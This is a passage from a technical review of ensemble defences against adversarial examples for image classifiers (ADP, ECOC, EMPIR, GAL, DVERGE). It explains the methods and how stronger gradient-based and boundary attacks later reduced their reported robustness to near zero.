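To measure transfer between members, they made separate three-by-three matrices for PGD and for MIM, which adds momentum to BIM by carrying part of each step's direction over to the next. The entries are accuracies for untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success, and success rates for targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong class. ADP substantially reduced transfer in both settings at a budget of 0.05, five times the smallest budget in the white-box tests on CIFAR-10. The matrices cover only attacks on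 single members, not on the combined output.

Pang and colleagues wrote that neither ADP nor existing defences could prevent errors under stronger white-box attacks, including those with large perturbations. They proposed using the diversity score to detect such adversarial examples instead.

### Signs that the attack had stopped too early

Tramèr and colleagues began their re-examination with the loss. It seemed unlikely to cause gradient masking, so they expected standard attacks on the combined output to work. They then noticed several oddities in the published results.

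At a perturbation budget of 0.02, ADP scored higher than adversarial training under BIM (31.0% against 27.8%) but lower under PGD (30.4% against 32.8%). ADP's apparent lead of 30.4% to 27.8% comes from comparing its PGD result with adversarial training's BIM result. The BIM result was surprising for a method that never trains on adversarial examples, although the comparison used a milder version of adversarial training in which half the images were clean.

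It is also odd that BIM was often more effective than PGD, including at a budget of 0.01. The two attacks differ only in that PGD starts from a random point, which usually helps an attacker who can make several attempts.

The likely cause was the short search. BIM, PGD and MIM had each taken 10 steps of size ε/10, so no pixel could move by more than ε. When the search starts at the original image, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. PGD's random start makes this worse, because a pixel that starts at −ε/2 can get no further than +ε/2, even if the most damaging value is +ε. This would explain why BIM sometimes did better than PGD.

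Using several attacks gave the original paper little protection against this problem, because BIM, PGD and MIM are so similar that if one stops too early, the others probably will too. Tramèr and colleagues also thought 1,000 steps was somewhat low for the Carlini–Wagner attack, because it has to tune one of its own settings as it runs.

### From 48% to zero

For their own attack, Tramèr and colleagues used the trained networks and evaluation code that Pang and colleagues had released. They kept the budget at 0.01 and continued to attack the combined output, strengthening the search one change at a time:

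| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of 0.001 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Larger steps alone removed almost half of the apparent robustness. With steps of 0.003, ten steps can cover three times the budget, so a pixel can cross the whole permitted range with steps left to change direction. Using more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggested that each PGD run had converged, but running the attack three times per image lowered accuracy again.

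For the images that PGD could not break, Tramèr and colleagues used the Brendel–Bethge attack. PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards, whereas the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. It therefore depends less on the gradient around the original image. Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the permitted one, and then ran 20 steps of the Brendel–Bethge attack.

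Pang and colleagues had therefore correctly attacked the combined output but had not run the attack to convergence. The final 0% was reached with less than a third of the usual budget. None of the changes was designed specifically for ADP or needed the reweighting of members that MORA, a 2022 attack, applied to this and other ensembles. The same 2020 paper also broke two ensembles built on other principles, ECOC and EMPIR.

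*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reached the same diagnosis with a set of automatic checks for common faults in attacks. The convergence check flagged the 10-step attack on all 100 images tested. Increasing the steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to zero, as did each of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which adjust the step size automatically. These tests used a budget of 0.031, so the starting accuracy of 48% is hard to reconcile with the 30.4% that Pang and colleagues had reported at the smaller budget of 0.02, but the final accuracy of zero agrees with the earlier break.

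### Later figures from ADP's authors

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences they had broken. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues don't name the team that didn't reply.

Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, who co-wrote the ADP paper, had by then also co-written a paper that reported much lower figures for their method. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., December 2019) compared eight CIFAR-10 models, including ADP, at the usual budget of 8/255. Its tests included 𝒩ATTACK, which uses the model's output scores without access to its weights, with up to 20,000 queries. The transfer attack in the last row used an adversarially trained surrogate.

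| Attack at 8/255 | One undefended ResNet-56 | ADP | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.6% | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| BIM, 20 steps | 0.0% | 12.2% | 48.3% |
| 𝒩ATTACK | 0.0% | 2.4% | 48.6% |
| BIM, transferred from a surrogate | 70.3% | 71.4% | 70.2% |

ADP looks as robust as adversarial training under the one-step FGSM attack, but falls 36 points behind under 20-step BIM. 𝒩ATTACK reduced ADP's accuracy further than BIM did, even though only BIM had access to the weights, so BIM's 20-step search was still missing adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training with PGD produced the most robust models in their comparison.

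ADP may have made attacks slightly harder. The median perturbation that 𝒩ATTACK needed was 0.005 for ADP, compared with 0.002 for the undefended network and 0.030 for adversarial training. But the undefended model was a single network, so some of ADP's advantage may have come from averaging several members' predictions.

### An attacker who can only query the ensemble

Even if ADP fails against an attacker who has its weights, low transfer could still help against one who doesn't. The benchmark's transfer results offer little support for this, since ADP scored only 1.1 points higher than a single undefended network. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested ADP against an attacker who could also query it.

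As in that study, the attacker uses the target to label training images, trains a surrogate on those labels and transfers an attack from the surrogate. The attacker may have all of the training images or only some. Over several rounds, the attacker adds altered copies of the images, also labelled by the target, so that the surrogate imitates the target more closely.

Mahmood and colleagues built ADP from three ResNet-56s, larger than the originals, with the original values of α and β. They compared it with a single undefended ResNet-56, for which the attacker trained a separate surrogate. On clean images, ADP was slightly more accurate, at 94.3% against 92.8%. Under untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10, it did worse however much of the training data the attacker had:

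| Share of training images available | One undefended network | ADP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 22.7% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 17.6% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 14.7% |

With all the training images and PGD instead of MIM, the undefended network kept 37.4% accuracy and ADP kept 22.6%. ADP's disadvantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where the undefended network scored 11.1% and ADP scored 10.4% under MIM.

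Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation for ADP's poor result on CIFAR-10. In their other test, where the attacker trained the surrogate on the original labels and never queried the target, the two models were almost level under MIM, with 38.5% for ADP and 38.4% for the single network. Querying the target therefore helped the attacker more against ADP than against the single network. Averaging three networks may smooth out their individual quirks and make the ensemble's labels easier for a surrogate to imitate. If so, an ordinary ensemble might have the same weakness, but the comparison did not include one.

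## Different tasks and different precision (ECOC and EMPIR)

ADP gives every member the same task and adds a loss term that rewards differences between them. Two other defences make the members different by design. In ECOC (error-correcting output codes), each member performs a different classification task on the same image. In EMPIR, the members store their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues broke all three defences in the same paper.

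### A different question for each member

Output codes are older than deep learning. In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, turned problems with many classes into sets of yes-or-no questions and trained a separate function for each question. Every class has a codeword, which lists the correct answers for that class. This is a code for four classes and seven members, where 1 means yes:

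| Class | 1: cat? | 2: cat or ship? | 3: cat or car? | 4: not a dog? | 5: cat or dog? | 6: not a car? | 7: not a ship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ensemble collects the seven answers and picks the class whose codeword differs from them in the fewest places. Any two codewords in the table differ in exactly four places. Suppose member 5 gets a picture of a cat wrong, so the answers are 1111011. They differ from the codeword for "cat" in one place, from those for "car" and "ship" in three, and from that for "dog" in five, so the ensemble still picks "cat". If member 6 also gets it wrong, "cat" and "car" tie at two places.

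A code whose codewords differ in at least d places can correct any ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong answers, which is one for the code in this table. A network's usual output, with one unit per class, amounts to a code with d = 2, so it cannot correct any.

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, used codewords of 16, 32 and 64 bits, any two of which differ in half their bits. Their 32-bit code can therefore correct seven wrong bits. They trained four networks, each supplying a quarter of the bits, rather than 32 separate networks.

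They also replaced the count of differing places with a smoother score. The function tanh squeezes each logit z into the range from −1 to 1, and the codewords use −1 in place of 0. The probability of class k is then

$$p(k) = \frac{\max(\tanh(z) \cdot C_k,\, 0)}{\sum_i \max(\tanh(z) \cdot C_i,\, 0)}$$

where C_k is the codeword of class k. In the example with one wrong answer, if every member is fully confident, "cat" scores 5, "car" and "ship" score 1 each, and "dog" scores −3, which counts as zero. The probability of "cat" is 5/7, or 0.71. Verma and Swami argued that this makes an attacker's job harder. Changing one logit can be enough to fool an ordinary network, but here the attacker has to change several.

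### Errors that arrive together

The code can correct any seven wrong bits out of 32, even if an attacker chooses which seven. But it doesn't limit how many bits a single perturbation can flip. For ordinary mistakes, the number of wrong bits is limited because the members err more or less independently.

In the small table, the codewords for cat and car differ at members 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the ensemble mistakes a cat for a car only if at least three of those four are wrong. If each member erred independently on one picture in ten, this would happen on about 0.4% of pictures. Dietterich and Bakiri wrote that codes work only when the errors in different bits are relatively uncorrelated. They advised against giving two members similar or opposite questions, since a classifier tends to make the same mistakes on a question and its negation.

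The three errors an attacker needs don't have to be independent. All the members receive the same pixels, and although members 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different tasks, each has to distinguish cats from cars. A perturbation that adds car-like features can push all four towards the wrong answer at once. Increasing the distance between the codewords doesn't avoid this, because each extra position where they differ adds another member that has to distinguish cats from cars.

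Verma and Swami acknowledged in a footnote that coding theory deals with random noise and that adversarial perturbations aren't random, but they still thought the analogy was useful. Even without an attacker, the analogy depends heavily on the members' noise being independent. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) proved that the error added by independent noise shrinks exponentially as the codewords move apart. They also proved that when the members share noise about particular classes, no choice of codewords removes the added error.

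### A claim of 57% and a warning sign

Verma and Swami attacked the combined output with full access to the weights. These are their CIFAR-10 results for PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary output | 86.4% | 7.0% |
| One network, 16-bit code | 86.6% | 9.9% |
| Two networks, one bit per class | 87.7% | 10.0% |
| Four networks, 16-bit code | 88.8% | 51.5% |
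| Four networks, 32-bit code | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Four networks, 64-bit code | 89.6% | 60.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The 32-bit ensemble beat adversarial training by ten points and lost no clean accuracy. Neither the code nor the separate networks helped much alone. Verma and Swami concluded that a good code needs separate networks to keep the bit errors from coinciding.

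They also plotted accuracy on MNIST against the perturbation budget, going past 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey. The resulting images are identical, so a classifier must give them all the same label, and its accuracy on ten digits should be about 10% at most. Tramèr and colleagues read nearly 40% off the plot at that budget, which means the attack had missed this perturbation, even though finding it requires no gradient.

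Verma and Swami took this curve as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell sharply around a budget of 0.5 and approached zero at larger budgets. But Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that accuracy should already have collapsed at a budget of 0.5, so something had to be interfering with the attack.

### Taking out the unstable steps

They found a likely cause in the code. Each logit passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function such as tanh. The program then took the logarithm of the combined result and applied a softmax, the function that normally turns logits into probabilities. The attack's cross-entropy loss then took a second logarithm.

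Mathematically, the first logarithm and the softmax cancel out, because applying softmax to the logarithms of a set of probabilities returns the same probabilities, but the chain loses information when a computer evaluates it. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z). At a logit of 10, tanh differs from 1 by about four billionths, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so a confident member's computed slope is exactly zero. The logarithms also cause numerical problems when a class's score is at or near zero.

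Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm and attacked the logits directly. They also replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus that of the true class. In the four-class table, getting a cat classified as a car then means lowering the sum of the logits of members 1, 2, 5 and 6, which has a usable gradient.

On CIFAR-10 at 0.031, the change cut accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. Three further steps took it below 5%:

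- They aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, because a search for one particular class can succeed where a search for any error gets stuck.
- They ran each of these attacks five times from different random starts.
- They counted a success at any of the 100 steps of PGD, including those that the search later undid.

Attacking ADP successfully had mainly required a longer search. Here, a longer search through the same chain would have had the same bad gradients. But the chain probably doesn't fully explain why the original attack failed. Verma and Swami's single network with a 16-bit code used the same decoder, yet the original attack had already cut its accuracy to 9.9%. Training the bits in separate networks must have made the original attack fail more often, and Tramèr and colleagues did not investigate why.

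### What independence was worth

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, using attacks that aimed at one wrong class chosen at random for each picture. They trained their own ECOC ensemble with a separate branch for every bit. Their attack also works on the raw logits, and at each step it pushes the bit that agrees least with the target codeword. Because the branches train separately, the attacker can often change one bit and leave the others almost untouched, so the independence that was supposed to protect the ensemble made it easier to force a chosen wrong answer.

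The attack succeeded on 98.6% of 300 CIFAR-10 images. It had no fixed limit on the size of the change, but the typical change was only about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale (root mean square), compared with about 2.6 for a Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network. Verma and Swami had also reported that ECOC often gives adversarial examples a low probability, which could help to detect them. Zhang and colleagues avoided these low probabilities by setting a larger margin for the attack. This raised the average probability of the wrong class to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 that the ensemble gave the correct class on clean images.

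Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, tested whether fully separate networks would be more robust than networks that share layers. They used a 16-bit code and limited changes to 0.031 per pixel. Under their strongest per-pixel attack, an ensemble whose bits shared layers in groups of four kept 1.4% accuracy, 16 separate networks kept 26.4%, and an ordinary ensemble of 16 networks fell to zero.

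They also counted the flipped bits. Any two codewords in this code differ in at least eight places, so four wrong bits can be enough to cause an error. With shared layers, the most common number of flipped bits was eight, as if the attack had replaced one class's codeword with another's. With separate networks, the counts spread down towards four. Sharing layers therefore made the bits fail together, the problem Dietterich and Bakiri had warned about.

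The 26.4% may still be too high, because all of the attacks were untargeted, and Tramèr and colleagues had needed targeted attacks and restarts to reduce accuracy from 20% to 5%. Longer codes didn't help either, even though they correct more errors. Separate networks kept 25.0% accuracy with 32 bits and 23.6% with 64. At a budget of 0.08, accuracy was about zero for every version. Work on output codes as a defence has still continued, for example in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025).

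### A vote between precise and coarse networks

*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) builds on reports that low-precision networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones. An ordinary network stores each weight and activation (the output of a unit inside the network) as a 32-bit number. A low-precision network rounds them to a few evenly spaced values, such as four values for two bits. One proposed explanation for the extra robustness is that rounding absorbs small changes before they can spread through the network. However, low-precision networks are also less accurate on clean inputs.

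EMPIR combines one full-precision network with two low-precision ones and takes a majority vote. In the CIFAR-10 version, both low-precision networks use 2-bit activations, but one has 2-bit weights and the other has 4-bit weights. The full-precision network is meant to maintain clean accuracy, and the other two are meant to add robustness. Low-precision numbers take less memory and computation, so the ensemble needs less than 25% more of these than a single network. Earlier work gave reason for caution about such combinations. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used small perturbations to break three combinations of weak defences.

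Sen and colleagues attacked the combined output on CIFAR-10. Apart from Carlini–Wagner, their attacks used a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one:

| Attack | One full-precision network | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.4% | 48.5% |
| FGSM | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| BIM, 40 steps | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| Average | 11.6% | 26.8% |

The main claim was the 15-point gain in the average. But an attacker can choose the best attack, and against PGD the gain was under three points. The table also contains two warning signs. One step of FGSM did more damage to EMPIR than 40 steps of BIM, and the undefended network kept about 10% accuracy at this large budget, whereas in Dong and colleagues' benchmark 20 steps of BIM reduced an undefended network to zero at only 8/255.

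A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is useless, but Sen and colleagues' code already substituted a smoother function when computing gradients, so rounding was not an obvious obstacle. The way they combined the members looks more doubtful. At each step, they averaged the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. If the attack fooled one member, that member would drop out of the average while the other two still outvoted it, and the next steps could easily undo the progress.

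### Attacking the average to beat the vote

Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest alternative they could think of, which was to average the three members' probabilities and run 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of that average. This attack reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Sen and colleagues had reported 13.6% at a budget more than three times as large.

This loss doesn't match the defence, because EMPIR votes instead of averaging. With two classes, if the members give "cat" probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.99, the average is 0.60, which favours "cat", but two of the three members vote "dog". The vote can also remain "cat" after the average has switched to "dog". Tramèr and colleagues knew about the mismatch and were surprised that the attack worked so well.

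This may be partly because PGD doesn't stop when the average crosses the boundary. With ten classes, a member can vote for "cat" only if it gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1. Two such members would keep the average at 0.067 or higher, so once the attack pushes the average below 0.067, at most one member can still vote for "cat".

The gradient of the averaged loss also helps. If p_i is the probability that member i gives the true class and L_i is that member's own cross-entropy loss, then

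$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x L_i$$

Members that still favour the true class get most of the weight. If a member that the attack has fooled starts to move back towards the true class, its weight rises. Sen and colleagues' rule made no such correction while the other two members still outvoted that member.

The attack can still waste steps on a third member that is hard to fool and whose vote isn't needed. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a loss that matched the voting rule would remove the last 1.5%.

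## Misaligned input gradients (GAL, 2019)

Gradient alignment loss (GAL) is a training penalty that pushes the members' loss gradients to point in different directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed it in the same year as ADP. GAL acts directly on the gradients that an attacker follows, whereas ADP changes which wrong classes the members favour. Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed robustness only to transfer attacks, and their paper reports no white-box attack on the combined output.

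### From gradient directions to shared adversarial examples

In the geometric account of transfer, networks share some of their adversarial directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi aimed to reduce this overlap, but existing ways of measuring it were too slow to run during training or used functions with no derivative. They instead used the angle between the networks' input gradients, which takes little compute.

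If two members' gradients point the same way, a step along them raises both losses, and the members probably share many adversarial directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, a small step along one barely affects the other member's loss. For two members, Kariyappa and Qureshi considered a cosine of −1 ideal, since a step that raises one member's loss then lowers the other's.

This reasoning holds for small steps. *LOTOS* (2024), another ensemble defence, describes the link between gradient direction and the size of the shared subspace as a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues had already found some evidence against it, as large perturbations transferred between ImageNet networks whose gradients were almost perpendicular.

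### Coherence and its smooth version

With more than two members, there are several angles to consider. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured alignment by coherence, the largest cosine between any two members' gradients:

$$\text{coherence} = \max_{a<b}\; \cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)$$

Only the most aligned pair affects this maximum, so training would adjust one pair at a time and progress slowly. GAL therefore replaces the maximum with a smooth function, log-sum-exp, to which every pair contributes:

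$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\big)$$

For N members, training minimises the average cross-entropy plus this penalty,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{GAL}$$

with λ set to 0.5 as a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness.

Suppose three members have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1. Their coherence is 0.8, and GAL is log(2.23 + 1.22 + 0.90), or 1.47. If the average cross-entropy is 0.2, the total loss is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.47, or about 0.94. Here are some other arrangements of three gradients:

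| Arrangement | Cosines | Coherence | GAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2.10 |
| Two identical, one opposite | 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1.24 |
| All perpendicular | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Spread evenly in a plane | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.60 |

The table shows that GAL only loosely approximates coherence. Two members with identical gradients and a third with the opposite gradient score only slightly worse than three perpendicular members, although any small perturbation that harms one of the identical pair harms the other equally. A perfectly aligned pair also raises GAL less in a larger ensemble. If all the other pairs are perpendicular, it raises GAL from 1.10 to 1.55 with three members, but only from 2.30 to 2.46 with five members, which form ten pairs. The penalty would be closer to a true maximum if the formula multiplied the cosines by a large constant inside the exponentials.

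Gradients get the lowest possible score when they cancel out, and this cancellation can hide adversarial examples from an attack that starts at the original image. *TRS* raises the related objection that opposite gradients make two members contradict each other instead of making them diverse. It penalises the absolute value of the cosine between the gradients, so perpendicular gradients score best.

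### Leaky ReLU and noisy images

Most image networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Its slope is zero for negative inputs, so the loss gradient contains many zeros. Computing the cosine between two gradients involves multiplying them entry by entry, and the product provides no training signal wherever either entry is zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi used Leaky ReLU instead, which has a small non-zero slope for negative inputs.

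The diverse ensembles also trained on a second copy of the data with random noise added, so that the gradients would differ in a region around each image and not only at the image itself. For CIFAR-10 the noise had a standard deviation of 0.045, or about 11 on the 0 to 255 scale.

The penalty slows training because it requires differentiating the gradients themselves. When Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20s on a single graphics card, GAL took 7.5 hours, compared with 2 hours for ADP and 1 hour for ordinary training.

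### Results against a surrogate ensemble

Kariyappa and Qureshi used ensembles of five networks. The attacker trained a separate five-network ensemble with the same architecture and training data as the target, computed perturbations that raised its members' average loss, and applied them to the target. An ensemble made a better surrogate than a single network.

These are the target's accuracies on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 members. The last attack is PGD with a margin loss in place of cross-entropy.

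| Transferred attack | Plain, ε = 0.03 | GAL, ε = 0.03 | Plain, ε = 0.09 | GAL, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.8% | 58.4% | 13.1% | 32.4% |
| FGSM after a random step | 25.7% | 64.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 8.6% | 67.7% | 3.2% | 44.2% |
| MIM, 10 steps | 10.2% | 50.0% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| PGD with margin loss, 30 steps | 18.7% | 53.2% | 10.2% | 25.4% |

At the usual budget, the strongest attack left the plain ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. Clean accuracy was lower with GAL, at 84.0% against 88.9%. At 0.09, three times the usual budget, GAL's lead under attack shrank to 8.5 points.

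The results depended heavily on the attack. BIM was the strongest attack on the plain ensemble but the weakest on GAL. MIM differs from BIM only in adding momentum, yet at the larger budget GAL's accuracy was 44.2% under BIM and 11.7% under MIM. Since one change to the attack had such a large effect, GAL's accuracy might fall further under better transfer attacks.

Other architectures gave similar results at 0.03. With small four-layer convolutional networks, GAL raised the lowest accuracy from 8.8% to 35.0%. Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested an ensemble of mixed architectures, which scored 10.6% with ordinary training and 42.4% with GAL. Varying the architecture therefore did little on its own, at least against a surrogate with the same mixture.

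Some of GAL's gain may come from training on noisy images. The paper describes this training only for the diverse ensembles and includes no ensemble trained on noisy images without the gradient penalty.

### Adding ensemble adversarial training

The leading defence against transfer attacks at the time was ensemble adversarial training, which trains a single network using perturbations from an ensemble of other networks.

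*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of that name to fix a fault in adversarial training with one-step attacks. Such training can make a network's own gradient misleading without making the network robust. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/256, one network trained this way kept 73.4% accuracy against a one-step attack computed on itself. The same attack computed on another network lowered its accuracy further, to 63.7%, which is a sign of gradient masking. When the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 35.2%.

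Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the training perturbations on other networks, which are trained beforehand and then left unchanged. The network in training can't weaken those perturbations by distorting its own gradient. Against attacks transferred from networks not used in its training, one large network, Inception ResNet v2, had a lowest accuracy of 55.6% without a defence, 65.5% with one-step adversarial training and 73.0% with ensemble adversarial training. Clean accuracy stayed near 80% in all three cases. The method did not protect against many-step white-box attacks.

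Using more varied source networks helped little. For a different architecture, adding a third fixed network to the first two raised the lowest accuracy under transfer from 66.0% to 66.6%. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the perturbations from the network being trained.

Kariyappa and Qureshi applied this method to whole ensembles, using FGSM perturbations computed on a pre-trained model with the target's architecture. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five transferred attacks for the ResNet-20 ensembles:

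| Training | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL alone was less robust and less accurate on clean images than ensemble adversarial training. It worked best when added to ensemble adversarial training. The combination raised robustness by 5.4 points at the usual perturbation budget and by 15.8 points at the larger one, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

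### Counting adversarial directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi also tested whether GAL reduced the number of perpendicular adversarial directions around an image. Tramèr and colleagues had introduced this measure, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had since extended it to the per-pixel budget.

The per-pixel method takes the sign of the loss gradient at every pixel and flips some of the signs in a pattern that makes the perturbations perpendicular. To get four perturbations, it flips one sign in every four, in a different position for each perturbation. Each perturbation then agrees with the gradient on three quarters of the pixel values. With 64 perturbations, each can agree on only 36 of every 64 values, so it raises the loss much more slowly. The count is the number of perturbations that fool the classifier.

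Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of the small four-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for between 4 and 64 such directions around each image. At perturbation budgets of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, the GAL ensemble was consistently less likely than the plain one to have a given number of these directions.

This was the paper's only search for adversarial examples that used the target's own gradient. A low count may mean that adversarial examples are rarer, or that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to them. The second happened in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. For the ImageNet network with the misleading gradient, the search found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the images at the larger budgets, which Tramèr and colleagues attributed to gradient masking. GAL deliberately makes the members' gradients disagree, which weakens the averaged gradient, so its lower count is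 hard to interpret without a many-step attack on the same ensemble.

### An attacker who also trains for diversity

The surrogate in the main tests was evidently an ordinary ensemble, because Kariyappa and Qureshi left attacks computed on diverse ensembles for future work. They suspected that diverse ensembles might make better surrogates. An attacker who knows that the target was trained with GAL could train a surrogate the same way.

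Yang and colleagues tested this with their own GAL ensembles of ResNet-20s. For each image they made 30 perturbed versions, using surrogate ensembles of three sizes, several attacks of 100 steps each and two loss functions. An image counted as correct only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.03:

| Members in the GAL target | Ordinary surrogates | GAL surrogates |
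|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.8% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 21.7% | 5.4% |

Plain ensembles of all three sizes fell to 0% accuracy against the ordinary surrogates, so GAL gave substantial protection against an attacker unaware of the defence. Training the surrogates with GAL removed most of that protection. At a smaller budget of 0.01, the five-member ensemble was much more accurate, scoring 78.3% against ordinary surrogates and 67.5% against GAL surrogates.

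Adding members made GAL weaker at 0.03, even though an attacker should then have more networks to fool. This may be because the penalty allows a few aligned pairs, and larger ensembles have many more pairs.

The members were also less independent than GAL is meant to make them. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* found low transfer between pairs of MNIST networks trained for perpendicular gradients, but in Yang and colleagues' three-member GAL ensemble on CIFAR-10, more than 80% of the adversarial examples made on one member fooled another. The loose penalty might explain this too, or the members' gradients might differ at the image but align a short distance away.

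*Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) describes a later attack that exploits differences between surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each as it runs. It outperformed other recent ensemble attacks in several black-box settings. Its surrogates need not have been trained with a gradient penalty, so it doesn't directly test Kariyappa and Qureshi's suggestion.

### How gradients change during an attack

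GAL compares the ensemble members' input gradients at the training images and at randomly perturbed copies of them. A multi-step attack computes a new gradient after every step, so the angle between the members' gradients at the original image directly constrains only the first step.

A picture with two pixels shows how much this can matter. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, and suppose that the losses of two members rise by

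$$L_1 = u + 10uv, \qquad L_2 = v + 10uv$$

At the original picture, the first member's gradient is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM on the first member changes only the first pixel. This raises L₁ by 0.1 and leaves L₂ at zero, so the attack appears not to transfer.

PGD on the first member, with steps of 0.025, also begins by changing only the first pixel. But the gradient of L₁ is then (1, 0.25), so the next step changes both pixels. After five steps both pixels have changed by 0.1, and both losses have risen by 0.2, even though the attack never used the second member. The cosine between the gradients at that point is 0.8.

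Training on noisy images only partly addresses this. In a picture with thousands of pixel values, random noise is almost perpendicular to any particular adversarial direction. The noisy copies therefore surround the image but probably include few points like those an attack reaches.

An experiment in *TRS* shows the same gap between one-step and many-step attacks. One of its comparison ensembles was trained with a penalty on the absolute cosine but nothing to keep the gradients from changing quickly. Under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, this ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 0.02, but 0.0% against 50-step PGD at half that budget. GAL differs from this ensemble in using the signed cosine and noisy images, but it didn't withstand such attacks either. When Yang and colleagues ran 50-step PGD with full access to a five-member GAL ensemble, its accuracy at a budget of 0.03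 was 0.5%. Kariyappa and Qureshi had never claimed robustness in that setting.

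## Distinct weaknesses for each member (DVERGE, 2020)

GAL compares the members' gradients at the training images and at random points near them, but a multi-step attack ends at a different point. DVERGE instead trains the members on the kind of image an attack produces. Each member learns to classify adversarial examples made against the other members, but not those made against itself. Yang and colleagues designed DVERGE mainly to resist transfer attacks. They tested ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, averaging the members' probabilities.

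### Distilling one member's weakness

The method starts with two training images. The source image x_s might be a ship, with label y_s, and the target image x might be a cat, with label y. DVERGE perturbs the ship until one of a member's hidden layers responds to it as that layer responds to the cat. If f_i^l(x) is the output of layer l in member i, before the activation function, the distilled image is

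$$x'_{i,l}(x, x_s) = \arg\min_z \; \|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

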